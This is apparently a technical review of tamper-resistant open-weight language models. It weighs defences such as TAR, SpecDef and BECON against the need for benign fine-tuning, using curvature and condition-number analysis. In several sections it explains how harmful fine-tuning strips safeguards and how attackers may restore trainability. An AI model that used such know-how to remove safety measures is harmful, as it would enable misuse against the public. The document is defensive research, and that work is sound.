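# Benign Fine-Tuning Performance of Tamper-Resistant Language Models

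## What tamper resistance promises and what benign fine-tuning needs

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which store what it has learned. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders can use the model only through an interface that the developer controls.

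Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that open weights widen research and make power over the technology less concentrated. They also note that users can switch off any filter outside the model, and that nobody can monitor use centrally or recall copies. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to remove a safeguard or add a harmful skill.

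Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives later changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning onerous. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe the same aim as increasing the number of training steps needed to turn the model to harmful use. They think this is useful against accidental misuse but much less dependable against a motivated attacker.

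Ordinary users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found in *TAMPERBENCH* that even training on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. Developers therefore want a tamper-resistant model to keep its safeguard through benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on a permitted task, and still learn the task.

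### How fine-tuning works

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how research institutions and individual developers use it to turn general-purpose models into domain experts, programming assistants or autonomous agents at fairly low cost. Research on defences usually uses simpler benign tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic or solving school mathematics problems.

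Training proceeds by small corrections. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. For language models it is usually the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and it shows which way and how steeply the loss changes as each parameter changes. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters downhill:

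$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the learning rate is too small, the parameters barely change, and if it is too large, each step overshoots and the loss can climb. Most practitioners use refinements such as Adam or AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter, but still have to choose a learning rate.

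Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. Training diverges when it makes the model worse, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count a run as diverged once perplexity has doubled, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.69 in the average loss.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For example, a user can add a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix alongside a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. Their product has the same dimensions as the weight matrix, but the user trains only 65,536 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million.

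### Families of defence

Some defences act during fine-tuning, and others repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that both kinds require control over the fine-tuning, which the publisher of open weights does not have. Only defences that the developer applies before release are built into the published weights. Six families of these defences recur in the literature.

- Training against simulated attacks: the developer rehearses harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights until the rehearsed attack gains little. TAR, which combines adversarial training with meta-learning, is the best-known case, and Booster is another.
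- Disturbing harmful representations: the developer alters the internal activity that harmful text produces in the model. RMU, for example, steers that activity towards a random vector on a hazardous subject while preserving it elsewhere; RepNoise and representation routing have related aims.
- Perturbation-aware alignment: the inventors of Vaccine observed that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's embeddings (its internal numerical encodings of text) much further than harmless fine-tuning does. They search for the shift that would do most damage and train the model to keep its safe behaviour in spite of it.
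- Coupling harmful learning to collapse: with methods such as CTRAP, the developer arranges for harmful fine-tuning to drag down the model's general ability as well, so that an attacker ends up with something useless.
- Reshaping curvature: the developer changes how sharply the loss bends around the released weights, which slows training. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, work with the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, add a second aim, to flatten the slope of the harmful loss near the starting point.
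- Filtering or suppressing knowledge during pretraining: the developer removes hazardous documents from the corpus, or goes further and trains the model to predict them badly.

Pretraining methods currently have some of the strongest resistance results. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning than post-training baselines did. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the corpus and, every 50 pretraining steps, took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. At about one billion parameters, their model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match the medical loss of an unfiltered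 model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone.

The side effects were larger close to the restricted subject, medicine. On biology questions, the suppressed model's loss was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.16 higher on general questions. Filtering alone accounted for 0.44 of the increase on biology, and suppression added the other 0.15. A user whose permitted task is close to the restricted subject can therefore expect to start fine-tuning from a higher loss.

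### The four immunization conditions

A defence that can interfere with permitted learning needs a definition of success that covers more than blocked attacks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. It assumes an attacker whose budget of training steps is too small to train a model from scratch, and it sets four conditions for a defended model $M^*$. Two of them, stability and trainability, compare $M^*$ with $M$, the same model without the defence.

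Resistance is the condition that concerns harmful fine-tuning. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold $\phi$ that the model must not pass. Under strong resistance, the model stays below the threshold however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, the model may eventually pass it, but the defender tries to make this take more training than the attacker can do.

Stability means that the defended model performs about as well as the baseline on harmless tasks before anybody fine-tunes it:

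$$g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$$

The function $g$ measures capability, $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference dataset, and the subscript 0 marks the model as released, with no further training.

Generalization means that the defence holds against harmful data the defender did not have. This is easier when the attacker's examples involve the same kind of harm as the defender's, and harder when they involve a different kind, for instance when a model is defended against toxic text and then attacked with dangerous questions and answers.

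Trainability is the condition on which benign fine-tuning turns. Someone who fine-tunes the defended model on an arbitrarily chosen harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$ should be able to improve it about as much as the baseline, in a similar number of steps:

$$L^*(t_1) \approx L(t_2), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

Here $L^*(t_1)$ is the lowest loss that the defended model reaches on $D_{\text{ok}}$ in $t_1$ steps, $L(t_2)$ is the lowest that the baseline reaches in $t_2$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in steps that the evaluator chooses to tolerate. The paper itself minimizes $g$, its measure of capability, which makes sense only if $g$ stands for a loss at this point. A fixed $\epsilon$ can mislead, since fifty extra steps are trivial in a run of 10,000 but double the length of a run of 50. A ratio avoids this problem. Steps to target is the number of training steps that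 a model needs to reach a stated accuracy or loss, and the slowdown factor is the defended model's steps to target divided by the baseline's.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues call trainability optional because a model that nobody can train on anything is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. They include the condition because commercial and research users benefit greatly from training models, and because they expect that without it, people who only want to teach the model a harmless task would have a strong motive to undo the defence.

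That second reason deserves more weight than the word "optional" suggests, at least for open weights. The provider of a closed model can offer fine-tuning as a service and fix a training recipe that works badly. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version but cannot replace the copies already in use. If ordinary users find those copies hard to train, some will probably look for ways around the defence, and malicious users can use the same methods. Others will switch to an undefended model, where the defence has no effect. A developer who publishes weights mainly so that people can inspect the model or run it privately could reasonably accept reduced trainability, but for one who expects people to adapt the model, trainability is a large part of the reason to publish.

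### Preserved performance is not preserved trainability

Developers often report that a treatment left benchmark scores intact. This is evidence of stability in the sense of the 2024 conditions, but it shows very little about trainability. For example, suppose a program multiplies its input by two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1. Setting $a$ to 1,000 and $b$ to 0.001 leaves every output unchanged. But the gradient for $b$ is now a thousand times larger, and any change in $b$ is multiplied by $a$, so one step of plain gradient descent on $b$ moves the output a million times further. A learning rate that suits the original program would therefore be far too large for the new one.

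Rosati, Zeng and colleagues did something similar to real language models. Their method, SpecDef, enlarges selected components of a few weight matrices and inserts layers that cancel the change in the output. Even when they multiplied those components by a billion, no score on four general benchmarks moved by more than one point. But when they fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged within about ten steps at each of five learning rates. Those runs used hazardous biology text, but SpecDef is meant to slow training on all data, so a benign task should fare no better. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can restore fast training, so the method may hinder honest users more reliably than determined attackers.

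An earlier and much smaller demonstration points the same way. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to lower its loss on refusals and raise it on harmful answers. The treated model passed their stability test, which measured its loss on 100 samples of general text. After 75 steps of harmful training, it still scored 1.22 on a five-point harmfulness scale, the same as the original model before any attack. They then tried a benign task, turning sentences about video games into structured records, which they chose because the untreated model did badly at it (0.1 on a measure of word overlap). The treatment seemed to prevent the model from learning this task too. Sample outputs show that midway through the harmful training the model was already producing strings of disconnected words, so part of its apparent resistance was probably an inability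 to write. The paper presents these results, which used 300 training examples, as an illustration of method, and they are too limited to support more than that.

A defended model can also lose some general usefulness and still fine-tune well, so measuring only stability can underestimate its trainability. Nguyen and colleagues tested resistance, general usefulness and trainability separately on a Llama-2-7B model. Before any fine-tuning, the defense had lowered the model's score from 76.30% to 71.74% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 58.96% to 55.26% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. After benign fine-tuning, the defended model came within half a point of the baseline on sentiment labels, beat it on news topics, and fell behind only on school mathematics.

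### What to compare

The step-count definition covers how fast a model learns and what performance it reaches. Someone adapting a released model also cares whether training is stable and how hard it is to find settings that work. This gives four ways to compare a tamper-resistant model with the undefended baseline.

Speed is the number of steps needed to reach the target, or the slowdown factor where a ratio is clearer. Final accuracy, usually called fine-tuning accuracy (FA), is the score on the benign task after a run of fixed length, so a model that learns slowly may score low only because the run ended too soon. Training stability describes whether the loss falls steadily or the run diverges. This differs from the stability condition of Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, which concerns the model before fine-tuning.

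Benign fine-tuning also needs a range of workable learning rates. Even an undefended model is sensitive to the learning rate. In tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, plain Llama-3.1-8B needed about 93 steps to pass 60% on a set of biology questions at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but only 10 steps at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. A defended model might match its baseline in speed and accuracy at one carefully chosen rate but diverge at nearby ones, so its user would have to search for a rate that works.

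## Theory: why slowing one task can slow every task

The range of learning rates that work depends on the shape of the loss around the released weights, and several defences slow harmful training by changing that shape. Curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move, matters most. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its smallest, $\sigma_{\min}$, is the curvature in the flattest. The condition number $\kappa$ is $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$.

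### Curvature and the largest workable step

Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the lowest point by $1 - \eta\sigma$. The distance shrinks if $\eta\sigma$ is between 0 and 2, but above 2 each step overshoots the lowest point and ends further away than it began. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if a loss's curvature stays between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, every step lowers the loss as long as $\eta$ is below $2/\sigma_{\max}$. Above that limit, a single step can still lower the loss if nearly all the error lies in flat directions, but any error in the sharpest direction grows from step to step.

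A loss with only two parameters is enough to show the consequences:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a x^2 + b y^2\right)$$

The loss has curvature $a$ in $x$ and $b$ in $y$, and its lowest point is at zero. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 1, the error in $x$ disappears in one step. The error in $y$ shrinks by a tenth at each step and takes 44 steps to fall to about 1% of its starting value.

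If $a$ rises to 100 and $b$ stays the same, each step at the old learning rate multiplies the error in $x$ by $-99$, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 970 in three steps. To prevent this, the learning rate has to be below 0.02. At 0.01, the error in $x$ again disappears in one step, but the error in $y$ shrinks by only a thousandth per step and takes about 4,600 steps to reach 1% of its starting value. The curvature along $y$ hasn't changed, but $y$ takes about a hundred times longer to learn because it shares a learning rate with $x$.

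A defence aimed at one task can slow another because training uses one learning rate for all the weights, or at most a few, and the sharpest direction of the loss limits how large that rate can be for every other direction.

The maximum curvature and the condition number are separate problems for a user, as the table shows with four versions of the same loss. The last column assumes a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$, which minimizes the loss along the sharpest direction in one step.

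| Curvatures | Condition number | Learning rate must stay below | Result at a learning rate of 1 | Steps to 1% error at $1/\sigma_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 44 steps | 44 |
| 100 and 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.02 | diverges | about 4,600 |
| 1 and 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 | about 4,600 steps | about 4,600 |
| 100 and 10 | 10 | 0.02 | diverges | 44 |

The default learning rate, here 1, fails on both losses that have a curvature of 100. Lowering it restores the original speed on the loss with curvatures 100 and 10, but no fixed learning rate helps much on the loss with curvatures 100 and 0.1. That loss takes about 2,300 steps even at its best learning rate, compared with 23 for the original loss at its own best rate.

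A user who finds a safe rate may still stop too early. On the loss with curvatures 100 and 0.1, 44 steps at a rate of 0.01 leave about 96% of the error in $y$. An evaluator who saw only this result would conclude that the model could hardly learn the task, when the run was about a hundred times too short.

### What an immunized model should leave alone

Zheng and colleagues build a definition of immunization on the condition number. They start from a standard guarantee for gradient descent on strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped losses with positive curvature in every direction):

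$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

$\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps and $\theta^*$ for the best parameters. The distance between them shrinks very fast when $\kappa$ is close to 1, but the guaranteed shrinkage is only 0.1% per step when $\kappa$ is 1,000.

Their setting is simpler than language-model fine-tuning. A developer releases a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and a user freezes it and trains a linear layer on top. Machine-learning researchers call this linear probing. Zheng and colleagues analyse a linear extractor and a squared-error loss, and count the extractor as immunized if it meets three conditions:

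- On the harmful task, the condition number is much larger with the immunized features than it would be on the raw inputs.
- On the other task, the condition number is no larger with the immunized features than on the raw inputs.
- The model still performs about as well on its pretraining task.

The condition on the other task corresponds to trainability, but it is weaker than the 2024 definition in two ways. First, it compares the immunized extractor with raw inputs, not with an undefended extractor, even though good features exist largely to make learning easier than it is from raw data. If the condition number for a permitted task is 1,000 on raw inputs, 10 with ordinary features and 900 with immunized ones, the immunized extractor meets the condition, but its users need roughly ninety times as many steps as they would without the defence. Second, the analysis considers only one other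 task, the pretraining task, whereas the 2024 definition covers any harmless dataset a user might pick.

The performance condition is easy to meet in this setting. If the linear extractor is invertible, it discards no information, so the best loss a user can eventually reach is unchanged. The defence then only slows the user's training, and a test that lets every run finish would miss the slowdown.

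Whether a developer can meet the first two conditions together depends on the data. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian for the user's linear layer is

$$H(\theta) = \theta^\top K \theta, \qquad K = X^\top X$$

where $\theta$ is the extractor, $X$ holds the inputs, and the covariance matrix $K$ records how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The harmful task and the permitted task have different covariance matrices but share the same $\theta$.

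Suppose the permitted data vary by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, while the harmful data vary by 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second. Both condition numbers are 100. If an extractor divides the variation in the first direction by 10 and multiplies it by 10 in the second, the permitted data vary by 1 in both directions, and the harmful data vary by 0.01 and 100. The permitted condition number drops to 1 and the harmful one rises to 10,000. This is the ideal case for a defender, since permitted training becomes easier.

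Zheng and colleagues point out that if the two covariance matrices have perfectly aligned singular vectors, in the same order of strength, no extractor can both maximize the harmful condition number and minimize the permitted one. If the two matrices are identical, the two Hessians are identical for any extractor, so slowing harmful training slows permitted training equally.

Between these cases, a defender can partly succeed. Suppose the permitted data vary by 100 and 1 in two directions, and the harmful data vary by 10 and 1 in the same directions. Shrinking the variation in the first direction by a factor of 10,000 raises the harmful condition number from 10 to 1,000 and leaves the permitted one at 100. This technically satisfies the conditions on both tasks, but permitted learning is much slower than it could have been, because an undefended extractor could have brought the permitted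 condition number down to 1.

For language models, the permitted tasks most at risk are probably those closest to the restricted subject, such as ordinary biology in a model defended against questions about pathogens. Glarou and Jaggi's results on biology questions are consistent with this, although they measured the loss before fine-tuning rather than the curvature.

Zheng and colleagues try to protect the permitted task with a training objective that has one term to raise the harmful task's condition number and another to lower the permitted task's. They prove that, under mild conditions, gradient updates on each term move its condition number in the intended direction. This gives the developer direct control over how much fine-tuning slows for permitted users, at least on tasks whose data the developer has.

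### Why a large condition number may not be enough

The guarantee above is an upper bound on the remaining error, so the error can fall faster than the bound does. For the loss with curvatures 1 and 0.1, the formula guarantees 1% error after 88 steps, but the actual run gets there in 44. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that a large condition number is necessary for slow learning but not sufficient.

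"Necessary" assumes that the user has picked a suitable learning rate. A user who trains at a thousandth of the best rate will learn slowly at any condition number, and a default that is too high for a sharply curved loss will diverge even when $\kappa$ is 1. With that qualification, the objection is sound, and it is easy to see in the loss with curvatures 1 and 0.001, where $\kappa$ is 1,000. Compare two starting points with practically the same loss:

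- From $x = 1$, $y = 1$, the loss is 0.5005. One step at a learning rate of 1 removes the error in $x$ and cuts the loss by 99.9%.
- From $x = 0$, $y \approx 31.6$, the loss is 0.5. One step cuts it by 0.2%, and halving it takes about 350 steps.

The Hessian is the same at both starting points, but the gradient's length is about 1 at the first and about 0.03 at the second. The second point is on a plateau, where the loss is high but nearly level, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

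Nguyen and colleagues formalize this in a theorem that gives a lower bound as well as an upper bound. For learning rates below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, the excess loss after a given number of steps is at least a slowly shrinking fraction of the initial excess loss, minus a penalty. The fraction shrinks more slowly when the condition number $\kappa$ is large. The penalty grows with the learning rate and the squared norms of the gradients during training. To guarantee slow learning, a defender therefore needs both a large condition number and small gradients.

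The two starting points show how much the gradients matter. After one step from the plateau, the theorem puts the remaining loss at no less than 0.4975, and the true value is 0.499. From the other point, the same formula gives about $-0.5$. Since the remaining loss can never be negative, that floor rules nothing out, even though $\kappa$ is still 1,000. (In the printed theorem the sum of gradients omits the very first one. The recursion in the proof includes it, and these figures do too.)

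A small gradient could mean that the model has already learned the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the loss still to be removed lies between $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2/2\sigma_{\max}$ and $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2/2\sigma_{\min}$, so if $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny, a lot of loss can remain even when the gradient is small. On the plateau above, the squared gradient is 0.001 and the range runs from 0.0005 to 0.5, with the true value at the upper end.

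Rosati and colleagues doubt that flattening the loss can work by itself, because a user can take larger steps on a flatter loss. This objection applies when the loss is flat in every direction. For example, if both curvatures are 0.001, a learning rate of 1,000 reaches the minimum in one step. BECON, the method that Nguyen and colleagues derive from their theorem, aims for small gradients but also keeps some directions sharp, so the learning rate must stay low.

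How selective this combination is depends on the data. The developer computes the gradients and curvature on harmful examples, and the training objective, unlike that of Zheng and colleagues, has no term that protects permitted tasks. If permitted text activates the same sharp directions, the learning rate on permitted tasks is capped too. Measurements on one added matrix in a 0.6-billion-parameter model confirmed that BECON raised $\sigma_{\max}$ and lowered $\sigma_{\min}$ during immunization. Repeating them on permitted data would show directly whether the change was confined to harmful text. Without that test, the evidence of selectivity comes from accuracy after benign fine-tuning.

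The experiments support the theorem in part. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics with a fifth of the examples replaced by harmful ones. With ordinary safety training beforehand, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Adding the condition-number terms alone lowered this to 20.1%, adding the plateau term alone lowered it to 10.4%, and adding both lowered it to 3.7%. But when the permitted task was sentiment labelling, the condition-number terms alone cut the rate from 36.3% to 12.5%, close to the full method's 11.2%. On news topics, the full method was no better than the condition-number terms alone.

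The comparison can't fully separate curvature from gradient size, either. Calculating a large model's real condition number takes too much compute, so the researchers substitute the squared lengths of gradients from small groups of harmful examples. They lower the smallest and raise the largest, which changes the gradients as well as the curvature.

### SpecDef and training on all data

SpecDef relies on the sharpest curvature alone. Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to make training take more steps, but rejected both. A developer could place the model in a poor local minimum, but such minima seem to be rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. A developer could also move the model far from the weights that solve the new task, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the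 distance did not work.

In a neural network, curvature depends on the weight matrices. For a network with three layers, the block of the Hessian that links the first and third layers contains the second layer's weight matrix as a factor. The Hessian's largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, is at least as large as that of any block, so enlarging the middle matrix raises a lower bound on $\sigma_{\max}$. When the researchers raised the middle matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 in small networks, the average $\sigma_{\max}$ over 30 random seeds rose from about 1.5 to 580.

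The developer splits each chosen weight matrix into its singular values and directions and multiplies the largest values by a factor $\alpha$. The inserted layer divides by $\alpha$ in the same directions to keep the outputs unchanged. The SpecDef experiments on language models scaled the top 25 singular values of five randomly chosen layers. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds.

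The program from the previous section, which multiplies its input by $a$ and $b$, is a small example of this. Take an input of 1, a target of 1 and a loss of half the squared error. With $a = b = 1$, the largest curvature is 2, so plain gradient descent needs a learning rate below 1. With $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.001$, the output is still 1, but the largest curvature is about a million and the learning rate limit falls to about $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

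A learning rate can also be too low to have any practical effect, and Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at rates below $10^{-6}$. SpecDef reduces the highest stable rate towards this lower limit until no workable rate is left. The researchers suggest starting with $\alpha = 10^6$, the reciprocal of the lower limit, but much smaller values were enough in some of their tests.

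In the hazardous-biology test from the previous section, an unlearning method had first suppressed the model's knowledge of the subject. Every run diverged at $\alpha = 10{,}000$, and also at $\alpha = 2{,}500$, at all five learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$, some runs at the lowest rate did not diverge. When the researchers trained on harmful questions and answers instead, only some of the runs at the four lower rates diverged at $\alpha = 10{,}000$, but all of them diverged at $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$.

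None of the main experiments trains a defended model on an ordinary permitted task. They train language models on hazardous biology or harmful answers, and image models to produce nudity or imitate Van Gogh. It is therefore an inference that SpecDef would also stop someone from fine-tuning on, say, customer emails, but a strong one for large values of $\alpha$. The construction uses no data, so nothing in it distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. Rosati and colleagues describe their control as global, "for all distributions", and list as a limitation that the method prevents training on all of them. The Van Gogh test also comes fairly close to a harmless task, since imitating his style endangers nobody. The defended model had still not picked up the style after 50 passes through the data, while models with earlier protections recovered it within ten.

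The prediction for benign users is less clear at moderate values of $\alpha$, because the lower limit on curvature also depends on how the data line up with the enlarged directions. In the results on harmful answers, some runs can still train at a factor that stops every run on another dataset. Small factors can also speed up training. In the two-parameter loss, raising the flatter curvature from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the run from 44 steps to 7 at a learning rate of 1, because the curvature is still well below the level at which training diverges. Rosati and colleagues report a similar effect with adaptive optimizers. A lightly treated model could therefore learn a permitted task faster than its baseline with one random seed and diverge with another.

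Rosati and colleagues propose SpecDef to prevent accidental misuse, not to stop determined attackers. They suggest that future work could make it selective by linking particular kinds of data to particular singular values, as Zheng and colleagues try to do, and inflating only those values. The alignment problem would remain, because this approach works only to the extent that harmful and permitted data use different directions.

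### From quadratics to real fine-tuning

The proofs rest on assumptions that ordinary fine-tuning breaks, most obviously strong convexity. A language model's loss has almost no curvature in many directions and curves downwards in some, so a condition number based on the flattest direction can be enormous or undefined. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the smallest non-zero singular value of an estimated Hessian. But they build the estimate from a few groups of examples at a time. With batches of 16 split into groups of four, it can capture curvature in at most four of the millions of directions that a user could train.

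Their analysis also assumes that each step uses the whole dataset. In practice each step uses a small random batch, which keeps adding small errors in every direction. When the learning rate is above the limit, a run is then even less likely to escape the sharp directions, because even if it starts with no error there, it soon acquires some. Nguyen and colleagues leave the extension to random batches for later work.

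Adam helps more because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. In the two-parameter loss, the sharp direction is $x$ alone, so Adam can shrink the steps for $x$ without shrinking those for $y$. But if sharp and flat directions each mix many parameters, as they do when a defence works on the singular vectors of a weight matrix, rescaling individual parameters cannot fully separate them.

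Adam can also diverge on a model like the program with $a = 1{,}000$. At a typical learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Adam changes $b$ by about $10^{-5}$ per step, regardless of gradient size. The program multiplies $b$ by 1,000, so the output changes by about 0.01, a thousand times more than in the original program. Under plain gradient descent, the output changes a million times more, because the step also grows with the gradient. Adam removes only one of the two factors of 1,000, which probably helps to explain why SpecDef still works against it.

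With LoRA, the relevant Hessian covers only the small added matrices, so a model can be well conditioned for a user who trains those matrices and badly conditioned for one who trains every weight, or the reverse. In BECON, the developer shapes the curvature of one set of LoRA matrices and then merges them into the model. Users who later fine-tune the model train a new set or all the weights, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will encounter the curvature the developer shaped.

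The linear theory transferred poorly to a language model in one direct test. Zheng and colleagues found that their method remained effective on two kinds of image-recognition network. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on each of the three permitted tasks was slightly higher than with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on sentiment labels, for example, it was 38.6%, compared with 36.3% for ordinary safety training.

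The prediction about extreme curvature has held up much better. Rosati and colleagues ran all their main language-model tests with random batches and AdamW, and tested a 20-billion-parameter model with LoRA. The untreated version of that model needed about 190 to 580 steps to reach the target score of 60%, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, every run diverged within ten steps at all three learning rates they tried. They also tested three optimizers designed to account for curvature, and every run with these diverged once $\alpha$ was large enough, although the value needed ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

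So the theory can predict that a large enough increase in curvature will stop training, but it can't yet predict how much a milder defence will slow a given permitted task. To measure the slowdown, an evaluator has to fine-tune the defended model and its baseline on the task and compare how many steps each takes.

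## Developers' before-and-after tests: TAR and self-destructing models

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), who developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), fine-tuned their defended models on economics text and compared the scores before and after, but they did not put an undefended model through the same training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they describe TAR as the first safeguard to withstand a broad set of fine-tuning attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps.

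### How TAR trains a model

The developers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with eight billion parameters. They wanted it to fail on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Someone who guesses scores 25%. The training has an initial stage (step 1) and a loop (steps 2 to 5):

1. Initial safeguard. The developers train the model so that hazardous text produces random-looking internal activity. They assign each token a fixed random vector in each layer and push the model's activity towards it, while also training on ordinary text to preserve language ability.
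2. Simulated attack. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ or $4 \times 10^{-5}$. They keep the weights from several points along the run, so one run supplies attacks of several lengths.
3. Tamper-resistance loss. They test the attacked copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on, and measure the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The developers want it high, so the loss is the negative of the entropy.
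4. Retain loss. They return to the unattacked model and measure its ordinary prediction loss on harmless text. To this they add the squared distance between its internal activity now and its activity just after step 1.
5. Outer update. They combine the gradients of the two losses, change the unattacked weights, discard the attacked copy and go back to step 2.

For the weaponization safeguards, the developers repeated the loop 750 times. With a single simulated attack, each update is

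$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \lambda_{\text{TR}} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \right)$$

where $\delta$ is the total change that the simulated attack made to the weights, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts. With several attacks, the developers average the first gradient over them. They treat $\delta$ as a fixed shift, although different starting weights would have led the attacker to a different $\delta$. Tracking that dependence through a whole fine-tuning run is impractical for a model of this size.

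In the biosecurity version, Step 1 alone cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but harmful fine-tuning raised it to 59.4% on average. With the loop added, accuracy after harmful fine-tuning averaged 31.3%.

TAR also reduced the model's general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from which the developers removed subjects related to biosecurity, the undefended model scored 67.3% and the TAR model 54.9%. Part of this drop depends on the ratio of the two $\lambda$ values. When the developers lowered $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU, but its accuracy on hazardous questions after attack was 40.8%.

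### No term rewards permitted learning

The retain loss applies to the weights as the developer will release them, so it rewards stability in the sense of the 2024 immunization conditions. The tamper-resistance loss applies to the weights after fine-tuning, but only to hazardous text. Neither measures how well the model learns a permitted task. A term that did so would have the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{permitted}}(\theta + \delta_{\text{permitted}})$$

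where $\delta_{\text{permitted}}$ is the change that comes from simulated fine-tuning on a harmless dataset, and the loss is the model's loss on other examples of the same task.

TAR's simulations include some harmless fine-tuning. In the biosecurity version, some of the simulated attackers train on harmless text and switch to hazardous text partway through the 64 steps. In the chemical version, some train on harmless text throughout. But the developers score the fine-tuned copy on hazardous text in every case, so a model whose safeguard survives harmless fine-tuning gets a good score whether or not it learned anything from the harmless text.

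So TAR's objective doesn't distinguish between a model that learns economics normally while its safeguard holds and a model on which no fine-tuning works. The objective neither rewards nor penalizes the second outcome, provided the released weights still perform well. As in the two-parameter program, a model's outputs can stay exactly the same while its response to training changes enormously.

There is still some reason to expect the defence to be selective, because the tamper-resistance loss involves only hazardous text, and training on a distant subject may use parts of the model that the defence barely touches. This reasoning is weaker for closely related subjects. To represent hazardous biology, the developers used a general biology dataset and documents that another language model had labelled as cellular biology. A teacher who fine-tunes the biosecurity version on cell biology would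 therefore use much the same kind of text as the simulated attackers.

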